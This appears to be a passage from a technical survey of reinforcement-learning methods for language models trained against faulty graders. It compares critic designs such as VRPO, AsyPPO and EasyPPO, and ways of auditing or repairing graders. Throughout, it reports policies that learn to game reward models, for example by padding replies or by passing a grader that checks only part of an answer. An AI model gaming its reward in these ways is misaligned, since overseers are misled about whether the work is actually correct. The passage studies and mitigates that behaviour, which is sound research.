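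Here $q$ is the predicted distribution of the return, and $\beta$ sets how heavily information is penalised. Memorising one response requires a lot of information that is useless for other responses, so the penalty discourages it. A feature that reliably predicts reward improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, even if the grader is wrong to reward it.

The second kind adds two losses that keep the critic's internal features useful for predicting words. Both losses use a frozen output layer from a language model and apply only to the tokens where that model's predictions are most uncertain.

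The main test trained a dialogue assistant with a learned reward model. The average score was 85.87% before training. The table also includes a version that applied VRPO's changes to the reward model instead of the critic.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with changed reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
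| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| Last | 36.17 | 40.13 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

PPO's and GRPO's replies grew much longer as their scores fell, while the average length of VRPO's replies stayed between 94 and 95. Zhu and colleagues conclude that PPO and GRPO had learned to exploit a reward model that favoured long replies. This is overfitting by the policy, and VRPO slowed it greatly. But VRPO still finished about two points below where it started. PPO at step 50 was as good as VRPO at its best, so stopping PPO early enough would have worked as well, as in the DFPO tests.

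At $\lambda = 1$, changing the critic should not remove a length bias from the average update. At lower values of $\lambda$, a critic whose estimates do not depend on length would give early tokens little credit for leading to a long reply. This may explain the result, but the experiments do not test it.

PPO's collapse also depended on the set-up. In the DVPO tests, which many of the same researchers ran with data from the same source, PPO still scored 85.20% after 500 steps.

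VRPO's gains in mathematics and science were smaller. Qwen3-8B trained with VRPO on majority-vote labels averaged 38.14% over seven tests, compared with 34.55% with PPO and 34.64% before training. With Llama-3.1-8B, only 42.33% of the training labels were correct. VRPO lowered that model's average over four mathematics tests from 25.31% to 24.85%, and PPO lowered it to 22.79%.

Zhu and colleagues also report that VRPO's explained variance rose during training. This does not show that the critic filtered out noise, because they compared its predictions with targets built partly from those same predictions.

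*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses two small critics. Critics trained on the same data made nearly identical predictions, so the method, AsyPPO, splits the responses to each prompt between the two critics and averages their predictions. This should limit the effect of memorising. If each critic memorises the returns of its own half, only one of the two predictions for any response is affected, so averaging halves the error. Averaging does not remove a systematic grader error, because it appears in both halves and both critics learn it.

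AsyPPO also ignores the advantages at the 20% of states where the critics agree most. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy has little left to learn there and might overfit. Ignoring these advantages raised accuracy by about 6 points when training used each response four times. Averaging the critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one, and the researchers infer that overestimation is not a major problem for language-model critics. They did not add errors to the rewards, so the comparison does not show which method is better when the grader is faulty.

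Prompts whose returns vary most can dominate the critic's training. *EasyPPO* (2026) addresses this by dividing each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns. With 0/1 rewards, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets 60% as much weight as one with a pass rate of 0.1. A fixed weight doesn't change the best prediction for a single prompt, so the method reduces the influence of noise without deliberately making the critic conservative or optimistic. Together with two other changes, it raised the best validation scores by 14.89% on coding, 2.28% on mathematics and 9.47% on search tasks relative to PPO. Shan and colleagues report that critics that reason in text are also more robust to randomness.

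### Auditing the grader

An audit checks whether an accepted response is really correct, which supplies the information that the grader's feedback lacks. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the policy update directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance probability and $p_H$ the probability of a hack. The simplest correction follows $-\nabla p_H$, but this may also make correct responses less likely if they share features with hacks. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along $g$:

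$$u = -\lambda_a\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g^\top \nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda_a$ sets the correction's strength. To first order, $u$ has no effect on the total acceptance probability. If the grader accepts every correct response, any probability that the correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses. When audits cover only some responses, $\nabla p_H$ is estimated from the hacks they find.

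Moya and colleagues tested this on a task in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model replaced digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. With ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The correction raised the share of correct responses to 97.2% when audits covered every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

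These results come from an easy case for auditing. The hacks all had the same form, so a few examples were enough to identify the direction to avoid, and the audits were always right. The guarantee also assumes that the grader has no false negatives. Real graders can have many unrelated faults, some of which a small sample would miss.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty grader with an exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact grader every ten steps, learning that would have plateaued was in most cases only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty grader wrongly rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

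Designers can also use audit findings to repair the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fine-tuned a language-model judge on inputs known to fool it. The fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.
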